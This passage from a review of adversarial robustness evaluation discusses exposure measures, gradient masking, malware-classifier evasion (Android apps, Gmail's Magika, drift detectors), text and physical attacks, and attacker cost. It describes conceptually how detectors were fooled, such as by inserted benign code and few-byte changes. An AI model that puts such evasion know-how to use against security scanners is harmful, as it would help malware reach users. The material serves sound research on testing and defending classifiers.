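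| Length of the input gradient | −0.17 | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| Boundary thickness (a margin based on adversarial examples) | 0.32 | −0.02 | 0.06 |

The margin had the strongest correlation with the gap, and Kim and colleagues conclude that raising the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalisation. However, the margin and the gap are correlated partly because of how they are calculated. The margin on attacked training images is close to a measure of robust accuracy on those images, which is one of the two numbers used to calculate the gap. For example, a network that misclassifies every attacked training and test image has a small margin and no gap. In the same experiments, networks with larger margins also usually had higher robust accuracy on the test images (τ = 0.60).

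Among networks with a similar loss, the length of the input gradient predicted the gap best, and Kim and colleagues call it the most reliable indicator of the gap. Longer gradients went with smaller gaps. But gradient length correlated only weakly with test robust accuracy, which was slightly lower for networks with longer gradients. An evaluator would therefore learn little from it about which network will withstand an attack.

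### Separating the easy comparisons from the hard ones

The second row of the table shows how an overall correlation can overstate a measure's value. The amount of weight change that a network tolerates had a τ of 0.59 with the gap, but this fell to −0.19 among networks with a similar loss. Kim and colleagues explain that the measure distinguishes robust networks from non-robust ones. It captured little beyond this distinction, as its correlation with test robust accuracy fell from 0.61 to an average of 0.29 among networks with the same training method, and to 0.08 among networks trained with the same number of attack steps.

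An easy distinction, such as separating defended classifiers from undefended ones, can contribute much of a measure's τ. Suppose a measure ranks ten defended classifiers above ten undefended ones and orders the classifiers within each group at random. It orders all 100 pairs between the groups correctly and, on average, half of the 90 pairs within them. Its τ averages 0.53, although it can't help anyone choose between two defended classifiers.

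Holding one setting fixed can also reveal a relationship that is hard to see across all the networks. One measure multiplies the sizes of the network's layers of weights and takes the logarithm. It ranged from roughly 50 to 100 for the smallest design and from 140 to 200 for a larger one, so comparisons between designs mostly reflected network size. Its τ with the gap was 0.18 over all the networks and averaged 0.37 among networks of the same design.

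Boundary thickness correlated strongly with the gap among networks trained with standard adversarial training, but not across all the training methods. The researchers who proposed the measure had compared only networks trained with standard adversarial training. Their evidence was sound for those networks, but it did not justify applying the measure to networks trained with TRADES or MART.

Kim and colleagues also changed one setting at a time and averaged the resulting correlations. They found large standard deviations and took them as a sign of how sensitive the gap is to the training settings. For some settings, the spread is partly due to how few values were tested. The number of attack steps in training took only two values, so each correlation was computed from one pair of networks and could only be 1 or −1. The average for the input gradient was −0.62, which implies the standard deviation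 of 0.78 that they report. The measure and the gap moved in opposite directions in about 81% of these pairs.

The study's controls are a good model for testing exposure measures, with boundary distance replacing average loss. Its attack is less suitable, because ten-step PGD produced both the attacked images used to compute several of the measures and the robust accuracies that the measures were supposed to predict. If a network's gradients were masked, both the measures and the accuracies could look better than they should, and this shared error would raise the correlation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might reveal other relationships, but they found that the margin and the input gradient correlated consistently with the gap on more than 100 RobustBench networks, across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

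Research on ordinary generalisation, without attacks, suggests reporting an exposure measure's results for the worst group of comparisons as well as the average. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) analyses 1.6 million ranking evaluations of 24 measures and looks at how each measure does in different environments, such as different training set sizes. No measure was reliable in every environment, and averages had hidden some of the failures. An exposure measure could likewise rank most pairs of classifiers correctly but always be wrong about the effect of, say, extra training data.

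*Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures are fragile and proposes testing how they respond to small changes in training. Modest changes to a network's size, optimiser or stopping rule barely affect its accuracy on new data, so a measure that captures the cause of that accuracy should not change much either. An evaluator could test an exposure measure the same way, by retraining a classifier with slightly different settings. If the classifier's sparsity doubled while attack results stayed the same, sparsity would depend on something that doesn't affect those attacks.

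### A measure that failed when the attack changed

Local intrinsic dimensionality is an example of why the test needs a second attack. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a way to tell adversarial examples from normal inputs. It estimates the dimension of the data around a point from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points are spread evenly over a plane, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside, so the dimension is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. In three dimensions, the number grows eightfold, which gives ln 8 / ln 2 = 3.

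With real data, the estimate uses the distances r₁ to r_k from the point to its k nearest neighbours:

dimension ≈ −1 / (average of ln(r_i / r_k)).

Suppose a point has four neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.7, 0.85 and 1. The logarithms of these distances average −0.303, so the estimated dimension is 3.3. For neighbours at 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, the average is −0.095 and the estimate is 10.5. In many dimensions, most of the space within a given radius lies near the edge, so the estimate is high when the neighbours are all about equally far away.

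Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have higher estimated dimensions than normal images. Normal images should lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. An attack can change every pixel, so it tends to push the image slightly off that surface, where the nearest neighbours come from more than one class. In one of their illustrations, an adversarial example and a normal one had the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance, the same average distance to them and the same estimated density, but the estimated dimension was 4.36 for the adversarial example and 1.53 for the normal one.

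To build a detector, Ma and colleagues estimated the dimension at different layers of the network for normal images, images with random noise, and adversarial examples, then trained a second classifier on these estimates. The detector could work with as few as 20 neighbours in a random batch of 100 images. It generally did better than several earlier detectors against five attacks on three datasets. Estimates from a simple attack could also help detect more complex ones.

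In 2018, Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences, including this detector, and it missed a different kind of adversarial example, one that the network misclassifies with high confidence. A likely reason is that Ma and colleagues' argument requires the example to lie among images of several classes, as it does when an attack stops just past the boundary. An attacker who pushes further into the wrong class can place the example, as the network represents it, mainly among images of that class, where the estimate may look normal.

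Ma and colleagues ran the attacks with default settings, acknowledged that these might not be the strongest versions, and left the effect of attack confidence to later work. They presented the measure mainly as a description of adversarial examples rather than a defence. It gives little information about exposure, because the estimate depends on where one altered input lies among the data and does not count how many perturbations or directions would have fooled the classifier.

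### Regions that exist and regions that an attack reaches

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) separates the question of whether vulnerable regions exist within a given budget from the question of whether a particular attack can reach them. Testing a measure of these regions against the results of one attack mixes the two questions, so a poor correlation could mean that the measure is wrong or that the attack is weak.

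On the existence of vulnerable regions, Huang studies how the share of vulnerable inputs grows with the attacker's budget. This share, which Huang calls vulnerable mass, counts data points that the attacker can move across the boundary, not successful perturbations around one input. Under the theory's assumptions, the number of inputs that become vulnerable after a small budget increase t is proportional to t^γ, where γ depends on the local geometry. At an ordinary smooth boundary γ is 1, so doubling t doubles the number of newly vulnerable inputs. If γ is 2, doubling t quadruples the number.

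Huang concludes that classifiers with similar boundary distances can become vulnerable at different rates as the attack budget grows. This is a reason not to summarise a classifier by one distance or one robust accuracy figure. But it doesn't favour an exposure measure over distance, because the distances for all inputs determine how vulnerable the classifier is at every budget.

To study how attacks reach the regions, Huang compares an attack's direction with the direction in which the remaining distance to the boundary falls fastest. Multiplying the cosine of the angle between them by the steepness of the fall gives the delivery rate, which is the attack's progress per unit of movement. The length of a successful perturbation is at most the boundary distance times a constant, divided by the lowest delivery rate along the parts of the path that make progress.

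In the running example, the boundary is flat and lies at a distance of 0.05, so an attack that heads straight for it needs a perturbation of 0.05. An attack at 60 degrees to that direction needs 0.1, and one at 84.3 degrees needs 0.5, the entire budget. At any larger angle, the attack fails and the evaluator sees no evasion, although one exists at a tenth of the budget. Huang interprets gradient masking as the gradient leading the attack in a poor direction while the vulnerable region stays where it was.

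The work is theoretical, and Huang describes its scope as structural, not algorithmic. The results rest on a dozen assumptions about how regular the boundary, the data and the attack paths are. Huang argues these are reasonable in many standard settings, but an evaluator cannot easily check them for a trained network. Calculating the delivery rate also requires the true remaining distance to the boundary, which the attack is meant to find. The distinction is most useful for designing the test. If a measure fails to predict the results of one attack, running different attacks can help show whether the measure or the attack is at fault.

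### Errors that can decide the result

Masked gradients can make a bad exposure measure seem to predict attack results. If the measure and the test both rely on gradient attacks, masking makes a classifier look safe in both, and their agreement is mistaken for evidence that the measure works. This error is easier to catch if the test also includes an attack that needs no gradient and one adapted to each defence.

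The choice of budget can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. On two images, classifier A above has boundary distances of 0.05 and 0.45, and classifier B has 0.2 on both. At a budget of 0.1, an attacker can evade A on one image and B on neither. At 0.3, the attacker can evade A on one image and B on both. Someone who chose the budget after seeing the results could make either classifier, or either measure, look better, so the evaluator should fix several budgets in advance and report the results for all of them.

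An imprecise greedy search can inflate the direction count, a problem specific to this measure. If the search is less precise on some classifiers than on others, their counts may differ for that reason alone. Repeating the count with more search steps would show whether it is stable. For a flat boundary, the evaluator can also compare the count with the correct answer, which is one.

With too few test images, the ranking that the measure is supposed to predict can be wrong. Suppose two classifiers have true robust accuracies of 50% and 55%. If the evaluator tests each on its own random sample of 100 images, the less robust one will come out ahead about 24% of the time. With 1,000 images each, this happens about 1% of the time. Using the same images for both usually makes a wrong ranking even less likely, because the classifiers tend to fail on the same images.

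The number of classifiers also matters, and more images cannot make up for too few classifiers. With six classifiers, a measure unrelated to robustness has about a 7% chance of reaching a τ of 0.6 or more. With 20, the chance is below 0.1%. These figures assume that the evaluator tests only one measure. An evaluator who tries 20 unrelated measures on six classifiers should expect at least one to reach 0.6 by chance.

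## Comparing the measure with real attackers and their constraints

The measures so far describe an attacker who adds a vector of limited length to a classifier's input. Someone trying to get malware past a scanner must instead change a program so that it still runs. This attacker therefore cannot produce many of the vectors in the allowed set A(x), but can make some changes that lie far outside it.

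### From a program to its features

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains actual objects such as programs, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that the classifier receives. A feature mapping turns each object into its list. For an Android app, the list might hold a 1 or a 0 for each permission the app could request and each web address its code could contain. The mapping is easy to compute but hard to reverse, because many lists match no working app and the mapping has no gradient to follow.

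A problem-space attack must meet four constraints. The attacker can make only the changes available to them, and the modified object must keep its function. The object must also look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the changes must survive automatic clean-up, such as the removal of unused code.

Changing one feature usually changes others too. For example, a new call to a system function needs valid parameters and imported code, which add features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η. An attacker who wants the input x + δ gets x + δ + η, and η can move the score in either direction.

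Two theorems connect the feature space with the space of programs. If no feature vector that meets the feature constraints evades the classifier, then no program does either. An evading feature vector guarantees an evading program only if the attacker can produce every vector that meets the constraints. An attacker who can freely change only some features can restrict the search to the subspace those features span.

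An evaluator can't substitute a norm ball for the constraints in the first theorem, because a working program may have features outside the ball.

### How the constraints change a direction count

A count over the full feature space can be too high for an attacker who can change only some features. If the boundary is flat, an attacker confined to a subspace has at most (αε/r)² perpendicular adversarial directions, where ε is the attack budget, r is the distance to the boundary, and α is the length of the unit gradient's projection onto the subspace. The count also can't exceed the subspace's dimension. Suppose the distance to the boundary is a tenth of the budget, which gives 100 directions in the full space, and the attacker can change 17 of 2,381 features. If those 17 matter no more than randomly chosen ones, they account for about 0.7% of the gradient's squared length, and the count falls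 from 100 to zero. If they account for 10%, it falls to 10.

The limit is even lower for an attacker who can add features but not remove them. If half of the remaining squared length belongs to features that the attacker would have to decrease, the limit halves again.

The count can also be too low. Suppose one piece of code adds features 1 and 2 to a program, and another adds features 2 and 3. Either perturbation may be enough to evade the classifier, but they are 60 degrees apart, so a count of perpendicular directions includes only one of them.

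A budget too small for the real attacker causes a larger error. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked two Android malware classifiers, using about 170,000 apps. DREBIN is a linear support vector machine that uses yes-or-no features. Sec-SVM is a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. The researchers had full knowledge of both classifiers and inserted code that was taken from harmless apps and never ran.

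Evading Sec-SVM took more than 50 changed features on average. For both classifiers, the attack still produced an evading version of every detected app that its software could process without errors, usually in less than 100 seconds per app. The evading apps resembled ordinary apps in size and similar statistics and differed little between the two classifiers, so the extra feature changes made the attack barely harder.

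An earlier study of Android malware had limited the attacker to 20 features. At that limit, Sec-SVM would look much safer than it is, and Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring the attacker's effort with a norm overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness. Hardening also reduced the number of malicious test apps detected before any attack, from 5,330 of 5,952 with the ordinary version to 4,108 with Sec-SVM.

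*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) explains why the size of a change hardly limits malware authors. Limiting attackers to small changes makes sense for photographs because people judge what a photograph shows by looking at it. Nobody judges malware by its appearance, so changing 1,000 bytes serves the attacker as well as changing 10 if the file still does its harm.

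They studied Magika, a neural network that Gmail used to identify each file's type and choose a malware scanner for it. The version they attacked read only 1,536 bytes of each file, so a change of a million bytes elsewhere in the file would have had a length of zero in feature space.

Nasr and colleagues fooled Magika on 90% of files by changing five bytes when they ignored the rules of file formats. When they required the files to keep working, they had to change 13 bytes to reach the same success rate on seven common formats. They concede that the number of changed bytes is not an ideal measure, but they use it to compare defences.

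### A malware classifier with a second check

A classifier is often only one part of a system. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) pairs a malware classifier with a drift detector, which flags programs unlike those in the training data. A human analyst inspects the 500 most unusual programs, so an attacker's program has to fool the classifier without ranking among those 500.

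The attacker knows 10% of the training programs, trains substitute models on them, and computes one perturbation to apply to all malware. The perturbation can only increase feature values. In Bodmas, a collection of Windows programs, Yang and colleagues allow changes to only 17 of the 2,381 features, because changing the others could break the program. In Androzoo, a collection of Android programs, they allow changes to all 16,978 features. The table gives success rates against the classifier alone, for perturbations computed on a substitute of the same design.

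| Collection | Limit on the perturbation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Bodmas | 0.25, with features scaled from 0 to 1 | 77.7% |
| Bodmas | 0.5 | 97.6% |
| Bodmas | 1 | 100% |
| Androzoo | 50 features, chosen from 200 | 72.1% |
| Androzoo | 100 features, chosen from 200 | 74.3% |
| Androzoo | 200 features, chosen from 1,000 | 98.3% |
| Androzoo | 500 features, chosen from 1,000 | 98.9% |

Seventeen features were enough to defeat the Bodmas classifier, so a small share of usable dimensions does not by itself make a system safe. On Androzoo, doubling the number of changes from 50 to 100 gained the attacker only two points. The attacker gained much more from being able to choose from 1,000 features instead of 200, although the number of changes also doubled. This suggests that the choice of features available to an attacker may matter more than the number they change.

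Adding a drift detector called CADE changed the pattern. CADE compresses a program's features into a shorter list, then measures how far the program lies from the average of each class. Beyond a certain size, larger perturbations evaded the classifier and CADE together less often, because they produced feature values unlike anything in the training data. A second detector, Transcendent, uses distance from a decision boundary, so it can accept a program far on the harmless side that CADE would flag.

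In the running example, a detector that flagged every perturbation longer than 0.3 would reduce the effective budget from 0.5 to 0.3 and the number of exploitable directions from 100 to 36. The fall in success that Yang and colleagues observed comes from their particular attack. An attacker with a larger limit can still choose a smaller perturbation, so raising the limit cannot make the best available attack less successful. Their attack computed each perturbation on one substitute model and did not try to fool the classifier and the detector together. Yang and colleagues also changed feature values but did not report rebuilding the programs, so it is unknown whether working malware would do as well.

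### Comparing digits with spam

In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) compared an image classifier with a text classifier. They trained a small network on MNIST digits and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact language model, to recognise spam among 5,574 text messages. The two were almost equally accurate on unaltered inputs, at 98.63% and 98.75%.

FGSM and 20-step PGD reduced the digit network's accuracy sharply:

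| ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% |

For the spam classifier, Hummel and colleagues applied a fixed series of edits to a few spam messages. They replaced some letters with digits, added spaces and appended a polite phrase. The edits did not change the classifier's label from spam to legitimate for any message. The classifier had missed one message before any edits, and the altered letters caused it to detect that message.

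Hummel and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the kind of data and must be tested for each kind. The advice is sound, but their experiment can't show that text is safer. The attacks on the digit network used its gradients, while the attacks on the text classifier were edits written in advance. Random noise on the digits would have been a closer match to those edits. The sample is also very small. Even if none of ten messages changed label, a true success rate of 25% would still be plausible. In earlier work by Dalvi and colleagues, a spammer who chose words to suit the filter got every message through.

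### What could a direction mean in text?

A text classifier usually turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and processes these lists in order. An attacker can replace one word with another but cannot shift an embedding by 0.01 in a chosen direction, because most points in the embedding space match no text.

Perpendicularity also loses its usual meaning when an attacker replaces words. Edits to two different words change separate parts of the input, so they are always perpendicular, whatever the words mean. The angle between two possible replacements for the same word depends on the developer's choice of embedding. A direction count would therefore mostly show how many words could each be replaced by itself to change the answer, and an evaluator could just count those words directly.

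The adversarial share is easier to apply to text. If each of ten words has four acceptable replacements, the text has 5¹⁰ possible versions, or about 9.8 million, including the original. If 9,800 of them fool the classifier, the share is 0.1%. The main difficulty is deciding which replacements keep the meaning.

Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay studied a different kind of dimension, the length of each word's embedding, in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers* (2024). They trained ten networks to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with embeddings of 100 to 1,100 numbers. Then they attacked each network by replacing important words with synonyms, and tested the altered reviews on all ten. Accuracy was 22% to 33% on the targeted network and 68% to 86% on the others. The gap was smaller for Twitter messages, with accuracy of 56% to 67% on the targeted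 network and 65% to 75% on the others.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference in embedding size. But they had only one network of each size, so changing the size also meant changing the network. The attack also stopped as soon as the targeted network's prediction changed, which left the altered text only just across that network's decision boundary. Changing the network can matter a lot even when the design stays the same. When Nasr and colleagues retrained Magika, a file-type classifier, with the same design but a different random start, the success rate of ten-byte changes fell from about 90% to 35%. To separate the effect of embedding size from the effect of changing networks, an evaluator could train several networks with the same embedding size and test the altered reviews on them.

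Combining three or five networks of different sizes by majority vote gave 64% to 86% accuracy on the altered film reviews. But the attacks had targeted single networks, and an attacker who knew about the vote could target the combination. Against Magika, changes computed on several substitute networks at once worked much better on a network the attacker had not seen than changes computed on one.

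### Rotation, lighting and physical objects

A limit on the norm excludes many ordinary changes to an image. Adding 0.1 to all 3,072 numbers of a small image brightens it, but a viewer would still recognise the object. This perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 5.5, eleven times the budget in the running example. Rotating or shifting an image can change the pixels even more.

Two classifiers can have the same boundary distance, direction count and adversarial share in the norm ball but respond very differently to a change in brightness. Suppose both have a flat boundary at a distance of 0.05 from the image. For the first, the direction u to the boundary has equal positive entries, so brightening every pixel by 0.0009, about a quarter of one brightness step, is enough to cause an error. For the second, half of these entries are negative instead, so the effects of a uniform brightness change cancel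 and the image gets no closer to the boundary.

An evaluator can measure changes such as rotation and brightness in their own units. Rotating an image from −30 to 30 degrees in one-degree steps, at 21 brightness levels each, gives 1,281 images, which is few enough to test them all. The adversarial share is the fraction of these images that the classifier gets wrong. Perpendicular directions are of little use here because an image follows a curve through pixel space as it rotates.

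Physical attacks have to work under many conditions at once. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an earlier attack on face recognition that used patterns printed on eyeglass frames. The patterns had to use printable colours, look like ordinary frames and keep working as the head turned. They were still sensitive to particular lighting and to the distance from the camera. In slides for a 2024 talk, Hammel shows a classifier that labelled an altered image of a stop sign as a 50 speed limit with 99.9% confidence, but labelled a smartphone photo of the same altered image as "stop" with 97.6% confidence. This single demonstration shows how an evasion that counts in the norm ball can fail once the image is photographed.

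A perturbation can also need to be longer if it must work from several views, just as Fort's multi-attacks must be longer to cover more images. With ten views, each 0.05 from a flat boundary, the perturbation needs a length of 0.16 if the directions to the boundaries are perpendicular to each other, but only 0.05 if they are the same.

Robustness does not reliably carry over even from one norm to another. The MNIST network that σ-zero fooled by changing a few pixels had been trained to resist ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and in Olivier and Raj's tests JPEG compression raised sparsity only against ℓ∞ attacks. A defence against small pixel changes may therefore not protect against rotation or changes in lighting, so an evaluator who cares about those changes needs to test them.

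### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works, which is seldom a gradient attack. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which had been uncertain about 9,000 web pages in July 2022. The great majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers have known for decades.

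*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detectors, pointing out that an outside attacker has no access to the model's gradients, that the detectors are not designed to answer outsiders' queries, and that their features are tightly constrained. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes that some alleged real-world attacks were the work of academics without malicious intent, so it is unclear who would carry out such attacks in practice.

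This evidence has gaps. An incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. The phishing sample contains only pages near the decision boundary. An attacker with gradients would try to push the score well past that boundary, as Biggio and colleagues' attacker did, and the sample would miss any page that succeeded. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

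Nasr and colleagues reply with a case where a gradient attack was the easier choice. Hiding malware from a specialised scanner is laborious, but a few bytes were enough to mislead the network that selects the scanner. Gmail ran this network with weights that Google had published, so anyone could compute its gradients. The researchers got one malicious PDF delivered to their own account, under conditions that kept Gmail's other checks from stopping it. Gmail has since adopted a defended version with different weights. Against that version, a well-resourced attacker needs 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

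Worst-case measures can also support guarantees that don't depend on how attackers usually behave. A proof that no perturbation in A(x) succeeds covers every attacker confined to A(x), however skilled or well funded, but not those who can make changes outside A(x), as malware authors can.

Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. Robust accuracy under a white-box attack does not measure that value. A spam filter's owner, who faces many low-effort attempts, may learn more by measuring how much effort a typical attacker needs. If a system's weights are public, its owner should assume that some attacker will use them.

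### Queries and labour as units of exposure

Measuring exposure by the effort an attack requires makes different kinds of attack comparable. Dalvi and colleagues' spam model already assigned a penalty to each word the spammer added. For black-box attacks, researchers usually count queries.

The adversarial share determines how many queries an attacker needs when guessing at random. In the running example, one success takes 67 million guesses on average, which is more than 180 years of queries if the system accepts 1,000 a day. An attacker who can see the scores needs 3,073 queries to estimate the gradient, which takes just over three days at the same rate. That estimate is enough to evade the classifier when the boundary is flat.

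Some queries are riskier for the attacker than others, because a query that the system recognises as an attack may get the attacker's account suspended. Suppose an ordinary query counts as 1 and a recognised one as 100. An attack with 1,000 queries, half of them recognised, then totals 50,500, while an attack with 3,000 queries, 50 of them recognised, totals 7,950. Counting queries alone would wrongly favour the first attack. Some systems also make querying difficult. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as several layers, the first of which try to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The final decision is not immediate, so the attacker must wait to learn whether a change worked.

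An attack also uses computing time on the attacker's own machines. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, recommend accounting for this time and find that some attacks can then reach notably higher success rates.

Labour is harder to count. In a 2021 competition, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than an attack algorithm. Submission times are only a rough guide to hours worked, but they suggest that saving queries took effort. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none included human work.

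Labour matters less when the attacker can reuse it. If an attack takes 40 hours to prepare at $50 an hour, the labour costs $2,000 for one evasive file but only $2 per file for 1,000, plus computing. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) points out that gradient attacks can produce adversarial examples on a large scale because they run automatically. The attacker must still be able to make the feature changes in real files, as Pierazzi and colleagues' attack did for thousands of Android apps.

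Anyone can run AutoAttack on an image classifier without having to design an attack, but designing an adaptive attack on a new defence still takes an expert's time. If software could design adaptive attacks too, such a defence would take less effort to break, even though its boundary distance, direction count and adversarial share would stay the same.
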